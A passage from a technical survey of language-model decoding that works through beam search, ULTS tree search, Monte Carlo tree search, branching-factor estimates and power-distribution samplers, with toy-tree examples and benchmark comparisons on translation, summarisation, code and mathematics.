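- After A, the probabilities are 0.38 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.31 for the end token.
- After B, they are 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B.
- The prefix AA always ends there, while BA and BB each have two equally likely continuations.

Greedy decoding goes from A to AA and finishes with a likelihood of 0.19. A beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B at the first step. At the second step, BA and BB each have a likelihood of 0.20, so the search drops AA. The likelihoods of BA and BB then halve, and the beam search returns an output with a likelihood of 0.10.

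### Length normalisation in practice

The usual remedy for overly short translations is the length normalisation described earlier. Suppose a search has found a 6-token translation with a log-likelihood of −4.8 and a 12-token translation with −7.2. The short one has the higher log-likelihood, but dividing by length gives −0.8 and −0.6 per token, so the long one then scores higher. Dividing by a power of the length instead also favours the long one whenever the exponent is above about 0.58, which includes the usual value of 0.75.

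In an ordinary beam search, all open prefixes at a given depth have the same length, so dividing their scores by length doesn't change their order. Length normalisation matters only when the decoder compares finished outputs with longer ones. It can't recover a good long translation whose prefix the beam has already dropped.

For the Edinburgh systems, normalisation raised the best BLEU score in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all of them. Quality still fell at larger widths. Normalisation therefore made quality less sensitive to the choice of width, but it didn't make the most likely outputs the best ones. This agrees with the results of the exact searches for the best normalised score described earlier.

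### Best-first beam search

If a narrow beam gives the best translations, a faster way to get the same result is useful. Clara Meister, Tim Vieira and Ryan Cotterell's best-first beam search (2020) returns the same output as beam search but can do so with fewer expansions. It keeps the open prefixes in a queue, ordered by likelihood:

1. Take the most likely prefix from the queue.
2. If w prefixes of that length have already left the queue, discard it.
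3. If it is a complete output, return it. Otherwise, run the model on it, add its extensions to the queue and go back to step 1.

A prefix is never less likely than its extensions, so prefixes of the same length leave the queue in order of likelihood, and the first w of each length are the ones beam search would have kept. The program saves work because some prefixes never reach the front of the queue. If the leading prefix of a 20-token output remains more likely than every other prefix in the queue, the program needs 20 expansions, compared with 96 for an ordinary beam search of width 5. On a flat tree it may save nothing. The argument fails for normalised scores, as the simple pruning rule for exact search did.

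The number of expansions alone doesn't determine running time, however, because beam search can run the model on all w prefixes at once, whereas the queue supplies them one by one. A later variant takes several prefixes from the queue at a time. It also adjusts their scores so that the search completes its outputs instead of repeatedly returning to short prefixes.

### Estimating the rest of the output

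Best-first search favours short prefixes because each added token can only lower a prefix's probability. Comparing prefixes of different lengths fairly requires an estimate of how much more likelihood each will lose. Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood-Tree Search (ULTS), a method by Grosse and colleagues, provides this estimate. Grosse's doctoral thesis, *Regularization in Tree Search Algorithms* (2025), gives a revised account of the method with more experiments.

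The unknown factor in a node's value is the likelihood of the best continuation. ULTS treats this likelihood as a random quantity and estimates it from a prior, an assumption about what the model's next-token distributions usually look like. The empirical prior is a collection of distributions that the model produced on training texts. The Dirichlet prior instead generates artificial distributions, controlled by a parameter α. When α is small, a few tokens get most of the probability. With 32,000 tokens, two independent draws from the same next-token distribution give the same token 24% of the time on average when α = 0.0001, and 86% of the time when α = 0.000005.

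From the prior, the program works out the likelihood of the best continuation at each depth, starting at the bottom of the tree:

1. At the last step before the depth limit, draw a distribution from the prior and take its largest probability. Do this many times and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, to the results.
2. One step higher, draw a distribution from the prior. For each token, also draw a remaining likelihood from the curve just fitted, and multiply it by the token's probability. Keep the largest product. Repeat this many times and fit another curve.
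3. Continue up to the root.

The calculation doesn't involve the language model, and the program can reuse the curves for every input. For a depth of 250 and a vocabulary of 32,256, the calculation took just under 11 minutes on a MacBook.

The original toy tree, where the best output is B followed by the end token with a likelihood of 0.36, shows how the search uses these curves. Expanding the root gives likelihoods of 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose the program then draws five samples of the remaining likelihood for each.

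| Sample | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

To select a node, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child that has the highest value in the most samples, until it reaches a node it hasn't expanded. A has the highest value in three of the five samples, so the program expands A. All three extensions are complete outputs, and the best has a likelihood of 0.20. The program passes this back up the tree, which sets the value of A to 0.20 in every sample. B now has the highest value in all five, so the program expands B and finds the output with a likelihood of 0.36.

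The program also uses these samples to determine when to stop. It ends the search once the best value in the tree exceeds that of the best complete output so far in no more than a chosen share of the samples, 10% by default. After the program expanded A, all five samples of B were above 0.20, so the search continued. After it expanded B, there was nothing left to explore. On large trees, the program also expands at most k_max prefixes at any depth, much as beam search does, and stops when it has collected k_max complete outputs.

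The search can pass values up the tree in two ways. It can give the parent the highest value among its children in each sample or, by default, copy the samples of the most promising child. Suppose two children each have a value of 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability, independently of each other. Each averages 0.2, but the higher of the two averages 0.25, so the parent's average is 0.25 under the first rule and 0.2 under the default. The lower estimate makes the search more likely to try the parent's siblings, and the default did explore more in the experiments.

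The main assumption of ULTS is that the next-token distributions at all nodes are independent draws from one prior. Real text violates this assumption because the next token is nearly certain in the middle of a long name but hard to predict at the start of a sentence, and some inputs are easier to continue than others. The estimate for a prefix depends only on its depth, so it is the same for two prefixes of equal length even if only one leads to a predictable ending. ULTS therefore favours the more likely of two unexpanded prefixes of equal length, as beam search does. The prior mainly helps it choose between prefixes of different lengths.

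The stopping rule doesn't give the guarantee that an exact search does, because the 10% is a probability under the prior. If the prior is wrong, the search may stop too early. Grosse reports that this can happen with the Dirichlet version. In real models, the distribution of the largest next-token probability has two peaks, which a Dirichlet prior doesn't fully capture, and the chosen settings slightly underestimated what remained to be found.

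### Likelier summaries

The first tests of ULTS used artificial trees with 8 tokens and a depth of 5, with probabilities drawn from the same Dirichlet distribution that ULTS assumes. ULTS found the best output with fewer expansions than beam search or plain best-first search. These trees satisfy the independence assumption by construction, so the tests on language models are more informative.

The 40-token GPT-2 summaries mentioned earlier come from a test on 1,000 Reddit posts. With the empirical prior and a limit of 20 prefixes per depth, ULTS reached an average log-likelihood of −18.31 with 138 expansions, while beam search of width 5 reached −21.33 with 196. The difference of 3.02 makes a typical ULTS summary about 20 times as likely, and ULTS used 30% fewer expansions. These figures come from the 2024 paper. The thesis plots the comparison, and the caption limits the claim of superiority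 to low budgets.

Although ULTS could expand up to 20 prefixes at each depth, it expanded only three or four on average. An ordinary beam search of width 20 would have needed 781 expansions in total. But there is no evidence that ULTS found the most likely summaries.

In Grosse's thesis, more likely summaries don't consistently score better on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ULTS still tends to offer a good balance between quality and the number of expansions. Grosse also cites Gian Wiher and colleagues' 2022 comparison of decoding strategies as evidence that people don't always prefer more likely text.

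The experiment can't show whether summarisation suffers from the beam search curse in its usual form. The decoder ignored the end token, so every summary had exactly 40 tokens and a wider search could not produce a shorter one.

### More likely translations and programs

The translation test used Google's T5-large on 1,000 English-German sentences, and outputs could end before the depth limit of 60 tokens. At every width limit tried, ULTS found translations with a higher likelihood than beam search did, and it used fewer expansions. But for all the methods, BLEU was best at widths of around 3 and fell as the width grew, while the log-likelihood kept rising.

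Individual translations show how loosely likelihood and BLEU are connected. For a sentence about Bavarian maps and French troops, beam search found a more likely translation than ULTS (log-likelihood −12.75 against −13.11), but its BLEU score was lower (0.40 against 0.46, on a scale from 0 to 1). BLEU is also crude on single sentences. Beam search correctly translated a complaint about out-of-date maps with "nicht auf dem neuesten Stand", but the reference has "nicht aktuell", and the translation scored 0. Grosse and colleagues chose these examples because ULTS had the higher BLEU score, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often ULTS scores higher.

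The likelihood comparison also scored beam search on a measure it doesn't use to rank outputs. In *ULTS*, the notes published with the program, Grosse points out that the standard beam search in Hugging Face's software library ranks outputs by their average log-likelihood per token, whereas ULTS looks for the highest total. The difference doesn't affect the 40-token summaries, because dividing every score by 40 leaves the order unchanged, but it could matter a great deal where lengths vary.

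A test on code suggests that it does. DeepSeek Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, wrote programs for the 164 tasks in a standard benchmark, and unit tests checked the programs. The A* search in the table is a best-first search that assumes no further loss of likelihood.

| Method | Tasks solved | Log-likelihood | Expansions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 14.0% | −28.0 | 399 | 13.6 |
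| Beam search, width 2 | 29.3% | −22.1 | 497 | 8.5 |
| A*, limit 2 | 34.8% | −17.0 | 268 | 7.2 |
| ULTS, limit 2 | 25.0% | −16.6 | 135 | 4.4 |
| ULTS, limit 3 | 34.8% | −15.5 | 147 | 4.9 |

With a limit of 2 prefixes per depth, A* is essentially best-first beam search, so it should return nearly the same programs as a beam of width 2 that uses the same score. Yet its log-likelihood was 5 points higher than beam search's, so most of the advantage of ULTS over beam search in this column probably comes from the methods using different scores. At the same limit, ULTS beat A* by only about 0.3, but it needed half as many expansions.

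Length also explains part of the gain. A search must run the model at least once for each token it outputs, so ULTS's programs averaged at most 135 to 147 tokens, compared with 399 for greedy decoding. The preference for short outputs, which does so much harm in translation, may have helped here by stopping the model once the function was complete. But likelihood didn't determine quality. ULTS with a limit of 2 found more likely programs than beam search but solved only 41 tasks, while beam search solved 48. A* solved 57 with programs slightly less likely than ULTS's.

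Expanding fewer nodes also doesn't always save time. ULTS was faster than beam search on code, but on the Reddit summaries with Llama 2 it took 4.6 to 5.2 seconds per post, depending on the limit, compared with 2.2 seconds for beam search with width 5. The ULTS implementation runs the model on one prefix at a time, while beam search processes all five together. ULTS is therefore more attractive when there is too little memory to process the beam in parallel, or if it is rewritten to expand several nodes at once.

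Searching for likely outputs makes open-ended text repetitive. Grosse and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 100 Wikipedia passages by 100 tokens and measured diversity from the share of two-, three- and four-word sequences that were not repeats. Beam search and ULTS both scored 0.33, while nucleus sampling, which draws from the most probable tokens at each step, scored 0.82. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was 86% for beam search and ULTS and 27% for nucleus sampling. Adding a repetition penalty to the search score raised diversity to as much as 0.83 and lowered the mean token probability only to about 65%. No one rated the texts, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer the penalised outputs to the sampled ones.

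### Searching for something other than likelihood

If likelihood is a poor guide to quality, a decoder can search the same tree with a different score. Often the better score can be computed only for finished outputs. For instance, whether a program passes its tests is known only when the program is complete. Monte Carlo tree search suits such cases. It selects a promising prefix, extends it, quickly completes the output in a step called a rollout, and scores the result. It then updates the average reward of each node along the path and chooses the next prefix using these averages plus a bonus for rarely visited nodes.

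A rollout that completes a 40-token output from near the root takes almost 40 expansions and yields a single noisy estimate. When likelihood is the objective, rollouts also waste information, because the model already gives the likelihood of every prefix. ULTS keeps the cycle of selection, expansion and backup but replaces rollouts with samples from its precomputed curves.

Some versions of Monte Carlo tree search replace rollouts with a second model trained to predict the final reward from a prefix. In translation, this search has been competitive with beam search. With 5 to 15 simulations per problem, it clearly outperformed standard decoding on a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With more simulations or a deeper search, accuracy levelled off and even declined slightly, so the predicted reward is also subject to a form of the beam search curse.

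In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compare likelihood directly with a trained score and ask when a wider beam makes answers worse. They note that earlier work on adjusting the beam width was mostly about speed. For example, Markus Freitag and Yaser Al-Onaizan made neural translation up to 43% faster in 2017 without losing quality. Dalal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Each edge of their tree is a whole reasoning step of about a paragraph. A beam of width k samples k continuations of each of its k prefixes and keeps the best k of those k² candidates.

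One score was the model's average confidence in the text so far (its negative perplexity). The other came from a process reward model, a network trained to estimate whether a reasoning step is correct. At width 1, the decoder takes only one sample at each step, so the score has no effect.

| Model | Accuracy at width 1 | Change at width 4, likelihood | Change at width 4, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|
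| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7% | within 0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 59.2% | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | 42.3% | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

A wider beam was worthwhile for every model with the trained score, but not with the models' own likelihood. The losses are less certain than the gains. For Llama, the standard error at width 4 was 3.4 points, so a drop of 5.4 points is about one and a half standard errors.

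Dalal and colleagues explain the contrast with a formula. Suppose one of n candidates is correct, its score is higher than the others' by Δ on average, and every score has random noise with a standard deviation of σ. The more wrong candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them gets a lucky score. The highest of their scores exceeds their average by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which is greater than Δ once n is above

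1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

If Δ equals σ, this limit is 2.6 candidates, too few for even a beam of width 2. The limit rises to 16 candidates (a width of 4) when Δ is 2.33 times σ, and to 91 (a width of 9) when Δ is 3 times σ. A modest improvement in the score therefore allows a much wider search.

The formula explains gains that fade as the beam widens, but not results worse than random sampling. Under its assumptions, the correct candidate is the most likely to get the top score, however large the noise, so choosing by score is never worse than choosing at random. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the higher-probability reasoning steps were probably worse on average, and reducing the noise would not fix that.

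Another approach varies the width within a single search, considering more continuations where the decoder is uncertain and fewer where the next step is clear. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) tested this with networks trained to estimate uncertainty about reasoning steps. The method did no better than ordinary beam search on models tuned to follow instructions. It did worse on models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the gap grew with the amount of computation. The networks had performed well on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on. The paper attributes the poor results to the search, which leads to texts unlike those examples, where the estimates are unreliable.

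ULTS also depends on uncertainty, but about what the search would find if it continued. More computation can always settle that, whereas uncertainty about whether a reasoning step is correct remains even after the program has explored the whole tree.

### Where likely sequences are still the goal

In some tasks, the user wants to know the likelihood itself. Cooper and colleagues use beam search to estimate how readily a model reproduces its training text. An exact copy is only part of the risk, since versions that differ by a word or a comma may also be likely. If a beam search finds ten near-copies whose probabilities add up to 3%, a user who samples from the model under the same settings has at least a 3% chance of getting a near-copy. A search error can only make this estimate too low. Model error in the usual sense doesn't arise, because the aim is to measure what the model would do,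 not to produce a good text.

Some recommendation and retrieval systems use beam search for a similar reason. They give each catalogue item a short code and use a model trained to predict the code of the item a user is likely to want. If the codes have four tokens with 256 possible values each, the tree has about 4.3 billion paths, but a beam of width 20 needs only 61 expansions to return 20 candidates. All codes have the same length, so the search can't favour short outputs, and each item has a single code, so its probability isn't divided among different wordings. A beam can still discard the best item at the first token if that token is improbable and the three after it are nearly certain.

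## Sampling experiments on the size of the tree and on favouring likely sequences

The b^d total counts every combination of tokens, however improbable. Sampling gives a better idea of how much of the tree a model uses, because it follows each path with the probability the model assigns to it. A sampler can also favour likely outputs without searching for the most likely one. Since late 2025, researchers have used this approach to get better answers to mathematics and programming problems.

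### The effective branching factor

The standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability is entropy:

H = −(the sum over all outputs y of P(y) × log P(y))

With natural logarithms, k equally likely outputs have an entropy of log k, so exp(H) converts an entropy H back into a number of equally likely outputs. On the toy tree, H is 1.64 and exp(H) is 5.2, so the choice among its seven outputs is only as uncertain as a choice among about five equally likely ones.

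The effective branching factor spreads this number over the N steps of the output:

B = exp(H/N)

A balanced tree of depth N with B branches at every node has B^N leaves, which equals exp(H). For the toy tree, N is 2, so B is 2.27, compared with a vocabulary of 3.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated B for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 outputs for each prompt, and the prompts included exam questions, news articles, stories and strings of random characters. For short outputs, they averaged the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step. For long outputs, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which approaches the average entropy as the text gets longer.

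Yang and colleagues compared base models with aligned models, which have had further training to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Alignment training reduced B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. In the strongest cases, B at the first few positions fell from 12 to 1.2. B also tended to fall as the output went on in both kinds of model, although unexpected text in the prefix could raise it again. The opening words seem to account for part of the difference between the models, since a base model's B also dropped quickly when it was started off with a few words in an aligned model's style.

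As an illustration, here is the number of paths in a 100-token output if the branching factor were the same at every step:

| Branches per step | Paths |
|---|---|
| 32,000 (Llama 2's vocabulary) | 3.3 × 10^450 |
| 12 | 8.3 × 10^107 |
| 1.2 | 8.3 × 10^7 |

Real outputs don't have a constant branching factor, and the values of 12 and 1.2 come from the first positions only. The sampling also left out part of the tree, because at each step it kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 90% of the probability. If one token has 91%, the cut removes all the others and the step counts as having a single branch. Over 100 tokens, the remaining paths could have as little as 0.9^100 of the model's probability, or about 1 in 38,000. The measured values therefore describe the tree a common sampler uses, which is smaller than the model's full tree.

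Without such a cut, the entropy H still limits how many expansions an exact search needs. The average log-likelihood of the outputs is −H, so the most likely output has a likelihood of at least exp(−H). Substituting this for g in the d/g limit gives at most d × B^N expansions. With a branching factor of 1.2, that is about 8 billion for 100 tokens and about 10^82 for 1,000 tokens, so even a branching factor this small doesn't guarantee a feasible search for long outputs.

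Samples also can't show which output is the most likely. LLaMA's most likely response to an instruction is usually empty, but the probability of that response is so low that 50 samples would almost never include it, and the 90% cut would normally remove it at the first step. To prove that a sequence is the most likely, a search has to rule out every rare branch like this one, no matter how few branches the model normally uses.

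### The power distribution

The power distribution raises the joint likelihood of every output to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P_α(y) = P(y)^α / (the sum of P(y')^α over all outputs y')

At α = 1, this is the model's own distribution. At α = 4, an output that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. As α grows, the probability of every output except the most likely one shrinks towards zero.

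Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, express the same idea as an optimisation problem. The power distribution is the distribution q that maximises

(the average log-likelihood of outputs drawn from q) + (1/α) × (the entropy of q)

The second term rewards variety. It disappears as α grows, which leaves the traditional objective.

Low-temperature sampling is an older method that looks similar. At each step, it raises the next-token probabilities to the power α and rescales them before drawing a token. The temperature is 1/α. The last column of the table shows its effect on the toy tree.

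| Output | α = 1 | Power distribution, α = 2 | Power distribution, α = 4 | Low temperature, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, end | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| A, A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| A, B | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| A, end | 0.125 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| end | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| B, A and B, B (each) | 0.02 | 0.002 | under 0.001 | 0.001 |

With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a probability of 0.38 as the first token and B 0.58, while low-temperature sampling gives A 0.60 and B 0.38. Low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities at the root (0.5² against 0.4²), regardless of what follows. The power distribution squares the likelihood of each complete output, then adds up the results for each first token. A's probability is split among three outputs, while nearly all of B's belongs to one, so squaring reduces A's total more. As α grows, low-temperature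 sampling approaches greedy decoding, which returns AA, while the power distribution concentrates on B followed by the end token.

This dependence on complete outputs makes exact sampling difficult. The total weight of the outputs that start with A is

0.5² × (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.25 × 0.345 = 0.086

and for B it is 0.4² × (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.9²) = 0.16 × 0.815 = 0.130. The second factor in each case is a sum over all continuations. On the toy tree it has three terms, but on a real tree the number of terms grows exponentially with the remaining length, and sums over continuations are #P-hard in the worst case.

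### Sampling by repeated revision

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, avoid the sum by using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method physicists introduced in 1953. It revises a draft repeatedly and needs only the ratio between the weights of two texts, so the total over all outputs cancels. Their program writes in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Add a block to the text by low-temperature sampling.
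2. Pick a random position in the text so far. Keep everything before it and rewrite the rest, again by low-temperature sampling.
3. Calculate r = (P(new)/P(old))^α × q(old)/q(new), where q is the probability that low-temperature sampling would have written that version from the chosen position.
4. If r is at least 1, accept the new version. Otherwise accept it with probability r.
5. After ten attempts, add the next block. Stop when the text is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

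In the toy tree with α = 2, a draft of AA might be rewritten from the first token as B followed by the end token. The new version is 0.36/0.20 = 1.8 times as likely as the draft, and squaring this gives 3.24. Low-temperature sampling writes AA with probability 0.276 and the new version with probability 0.379, so r = 3.24 × 0.276/0.379 = 2.36 and the program accepts the rewrite. For the reverse change, from B to AA, r is 0.42, so the program usually keeps B. The accept-or-reject step corrects low-temperature sampling's bias towards A. With enough attempts the results would follow the power distribution, but ten attempts per block give only an approximation.

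Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each problem and training makes the better ones more probable. They used α = 4 and scored one answer per problem. MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and the GPQA subset has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
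|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics without any training, and it did better on programming. But the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics problems. For a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO lowered the HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's 73.2% looks better than it would in a fair comparison.

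Low-temperature sampling accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500, and the revisions added the other 5.8. Because of the revisions, the program generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of average length (679 tokens).

Power sampling produces more varied solutions than GRPO. GRPO has an advantage with one sample per problem, but power sampling solves more problems with two or more samples, when only one has to be correct. Reinforcement learning seems to narrow the range of solutions that a model tries.

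### Faster samplers

Random rewrites often waste effort. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that a solution depends on a few early decisions, such as which proof strategy to use, and that most later tokens just follow from them. If a decision is at token 20 of a 1,000-token text, a random rewrite goes back that far only 2% of the time, so ten attempts leave the decision unchanged 82% of the time. Their method makes rewrites more likely to start where the entropy of the next token has just jumped, and adjusts r to keep the target distribution the same. In a simplified model, they prove that the number of rewrites needed grows with the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens.

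In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also skip blocks in which the model is nearly certain of every token. On HumanEval, 57% of blocks had low entropy throughout. Their program ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original method and had the best or joint-best accuracy in five of nine comparisons. It omits one correction from the acceptance rule, so it samples only approximately from the power distribution, even with unlimited attempts.

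Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* that the original program has a flaw of its own. It rewrites text only as far as the current end, so an answer can get shorter but never longer again. Their example is a model that gives an ordinary token and the end token a probability of 1/2 each at every step, with outputs limited to two tokens. With α = 2, a correct sampler should return a two-token output a third of the time. The flawed one eventually returns only single tokens, half of which are unfinished outputs. The flaw doesn't seem to have dominated Karan and Du's results, since their answers were longer on average than those from ordinary sampling (679 tokens against 600).

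Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, replace the revisions with 64 candidates that the model writes in parallel:

1. Before adding a token to a candidate, raise the next-token probabilities to the power α, add them up, and multiply the candidate's weight by the sum.
2. Draw the token by low-temperature sampling with the same α.
3. Every 64 tokens, check whether a few candidates have most of the weight. If they do, draw 64 new candidates from the old ones in proportion to weight, which copies the heavy ones and drops many light ones. Then make all weights equal.
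4. When the candidates are complete, return one of them at random, in proportion to weight.

On the toy tree with α = 2, about 38 of the 64 candidates start with A, 24 with B and the rest with the end token. All candidates share the same sum at the root, 0.42. At the second step, the sum is 0.345 after A and 0.815 after B, where the continuation is nearly certain. A completed candidate keeps its weight. The candidates starting with B therefore have 58% of the total weight and those starting with A have 38%, as the power distribution requires.

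The method resembles beam search, except that it selects prefixes randomly and its weights also reflect how certain the next tokens are. Like beam search, it cannot recover a prefix it dropped early.

On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, Power-SMC solved 71.5% of problems and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Metropolis-Hastings solved 70.6% and took 28 times as long. Across four models and four benchmarks, Power-SMC was the most accurate method without extra training in 13 of 16 cases. A simpler method, which draws 64 ordinary samples and returns the most likely one, solved 67.0% on MATH500. This doesn't show that the most likely answers are worse, because all 64 samples may be less likely than a typical sample at α = 4.

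The programming scores depend heavily on the test setup. Ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B solves 32.9% of HumanEval in Karan and Du's experiments but 64.0% in the later ones by Azizi and colleagues, so the improvement from Metropolis-Hastings shrinks from 29 points to 12. For Phi-3.5-mini, Metropolis-Hastings scored 15 points higher than low-temperature sampling in the earlier experiments and 3 points lower in the later ones. The reported 22-point lead of Power-SMC over GRPO is also doubtful, because the GRPO score of 56.1% is identical to Karan and Du's and lower than the untrained model's score in the later setup.

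### Choosing the exponent

These methods use the same α for every problem, usually 4. In *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five values of α from 1 to 16 on 20 MATH500 problems, with 16 answers per setting. Accuracy on one problem was highest at α = 16, while accuracy on another was perfect at α = 2. On average, accuracy at α = 4 was 17 percentage points lower than at each problem's best value.

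They also derive a formula for the effect of α on accuracy. Let P be the probability that a sample is correct, and let δ be the average log-likelihood of correct samples minus that of incorrect ones. Then

the rate of change of P as α increases = P × (1 − P) × δ

More sharpening therefore helps only if correct answers are more likely on average than incorrect ones. Suppose the three outputs beginning with A on the toy tree are correct and the others are wrong. At α = 1, P is 0.5, and the averages are −1.77 for correct outputs and −1.51 for wrong ones. So δ is −0.26, and P initially falls by about 0.07 per unit of α, reaching 0.38 at α = 2 and 0.14 at α = 4. For very large α, only the most likely correct output and the most likely wrong output matter. Mild sharpening may therefore help and strong sharpening may hurt if correct answers are usually more likely but the single most likely answer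 is wrong.

A program has no access to the correct answers, so Xiao and colleagues use agreement between samples instead. The program raises α if the answers that agree with most of the other samples also tend to be more likely, and lowers it otherwise. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B this solved 81.4% of MATH500, compared with 74.8% for a fixed α of 4. But the program finishes with a majority vote, so some of the improvement probably comes from voting. On a DeepSeek model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, a fixed α of 4 barely changed the MATH500 score (49.4% against 49.2%), while the adaptive method reached 54.9%.

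Theodoropoulos and colleagues instead run several Metropolis-Hastings samplers at once, each with its own α. Those with a low α try more varied solutions, and neighbouring samplers can swap texts. The swap always happens if the sampler with the lower α has the more likely text. If instead the sampler with α = 1 has a text of likelihood 0.20 and the sampler with α = 2 has one of likelihood 0.36, they swap with probability 0.20/0.36, or 56%. Swaps need no extra runs of the model, since the program already has both likelihoods. With Qwen3-8B, four samplers took only 3% longer than one for the rewriting work because they ran in parallel, but they needed 3.7 times as much memory for stored vectors.

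*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, which separates the reasoning from the final answer. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to answer *a* with a probability of 0.2 each, and one leads to answer *b* with 0.4. Answer *a* is more likely, with a total of 0.6. But squaring the probability of each complete output reverses the order, because *a* then has a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 and *b* has 0.16. The paper's method adds up the probability of each answer over many lines of reasoning before sharpening. Squaring these totals keeps *a* ahead, with 0.36 against 0.16. The method can also sharpen the reasoning, with a separate exponent.

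Two of these papers include tests of Qwen3-8B on the same 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Method | Theodoropoulos and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Low temperature | 73.0% | 55.0% |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 73.3% | – |
| Power-SMC | 65.0% | 47.2% |
| Several exponents with swaps | 78.3% | – |
| Separate exponents for reasoning and answer | – | 77.2% |

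Ordinary sampling's scores differ considerably between the two setups, but Power-SMC was about 8 points worse in both. Wang and colleagues found that Power-SMC was also worse than ordinary sampling on these problems for the other two models they tested. On the newer Qwen3.5-9B, Theodoropoulos and colleagues report that the original power sampling fell below ordinary decoding on most benchmarks, whereas their own method improved on it. A single sampler given the same amount of computation reached 75.3% on AIME with Qwen3-8B, so running several with swaps gained the equivalent of about two problems out of 60.

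Length probably explains part of the trouble. The exponent applies to the likelihood of the whole text, which can differ enormously between two reasoning traces of many thousands of tokens. If their log-likelihoods differ by 500, an exponent of 1.005 multiplies the odds between them by e^2.5, or about 12, while an exponent of 4 multiplies them by e^1500. Wang and colleagues therefore used exponents between 1.001 and 1.25 for the reasoning and between 1.5 and 8 for the answer. They set these separately for each model and benchmark, which would be harder for a user with a new kind of problem.

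Even the mild sharpening of the reasoning may be unnecessary. On AIME with Qwen3-8B, sharpening only the answer scored 77.2%, the same as mildly sharpening the reasoning too. Sharpening the reasoning with an exponent of 1.005 lowered the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 candidates from 82.8% to 78.3%. In this case, the improvement came from combining many lines of reasoning rather than from favouring the likely ones.

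### Likelihood and correctness

Zenn and Geiping directly tested whether more probable answers are correct more often. They compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen and OLMo models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Across different problems, an answer's likelihood was often a good guide to whether it was correct. When MATH500 answers were sorted into ten groups by likelihood, accuracy rose almost in a straight line from the least to the most likely group. Averaging over groups hides the variation between individual answers, so the link for a single answer is weaker. The link was also weaker, though still positive, for science, medicine and programming. On a test of following formatting instructions, however, base models' likelier answers were more often wrong. In line with the overall pattern, Guo and colleagues found that wrong answers had higher total entropy than correct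 ones on mathematics, programming and science problems combined.

A decoder, however, has to choose between answers to the same problem. For each problem, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers at low temperature and measured the correlation between likelihood and correctness. The correlations were spread evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, where they were positive on average. They tended to be higher for problems that the model usually solved.

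Differences in difficulty between problems can explain the contrast. A model's answers to easy problems tend to be both likelier and more often correct than its answers to hard ones. Likelihood then predicts correctness across problems even if the likelier of two answers to the same problem is no more often correct. The correlations within problems may also be somewhat too low, because low-temperature sampling had already removed most of the unlikely answers.

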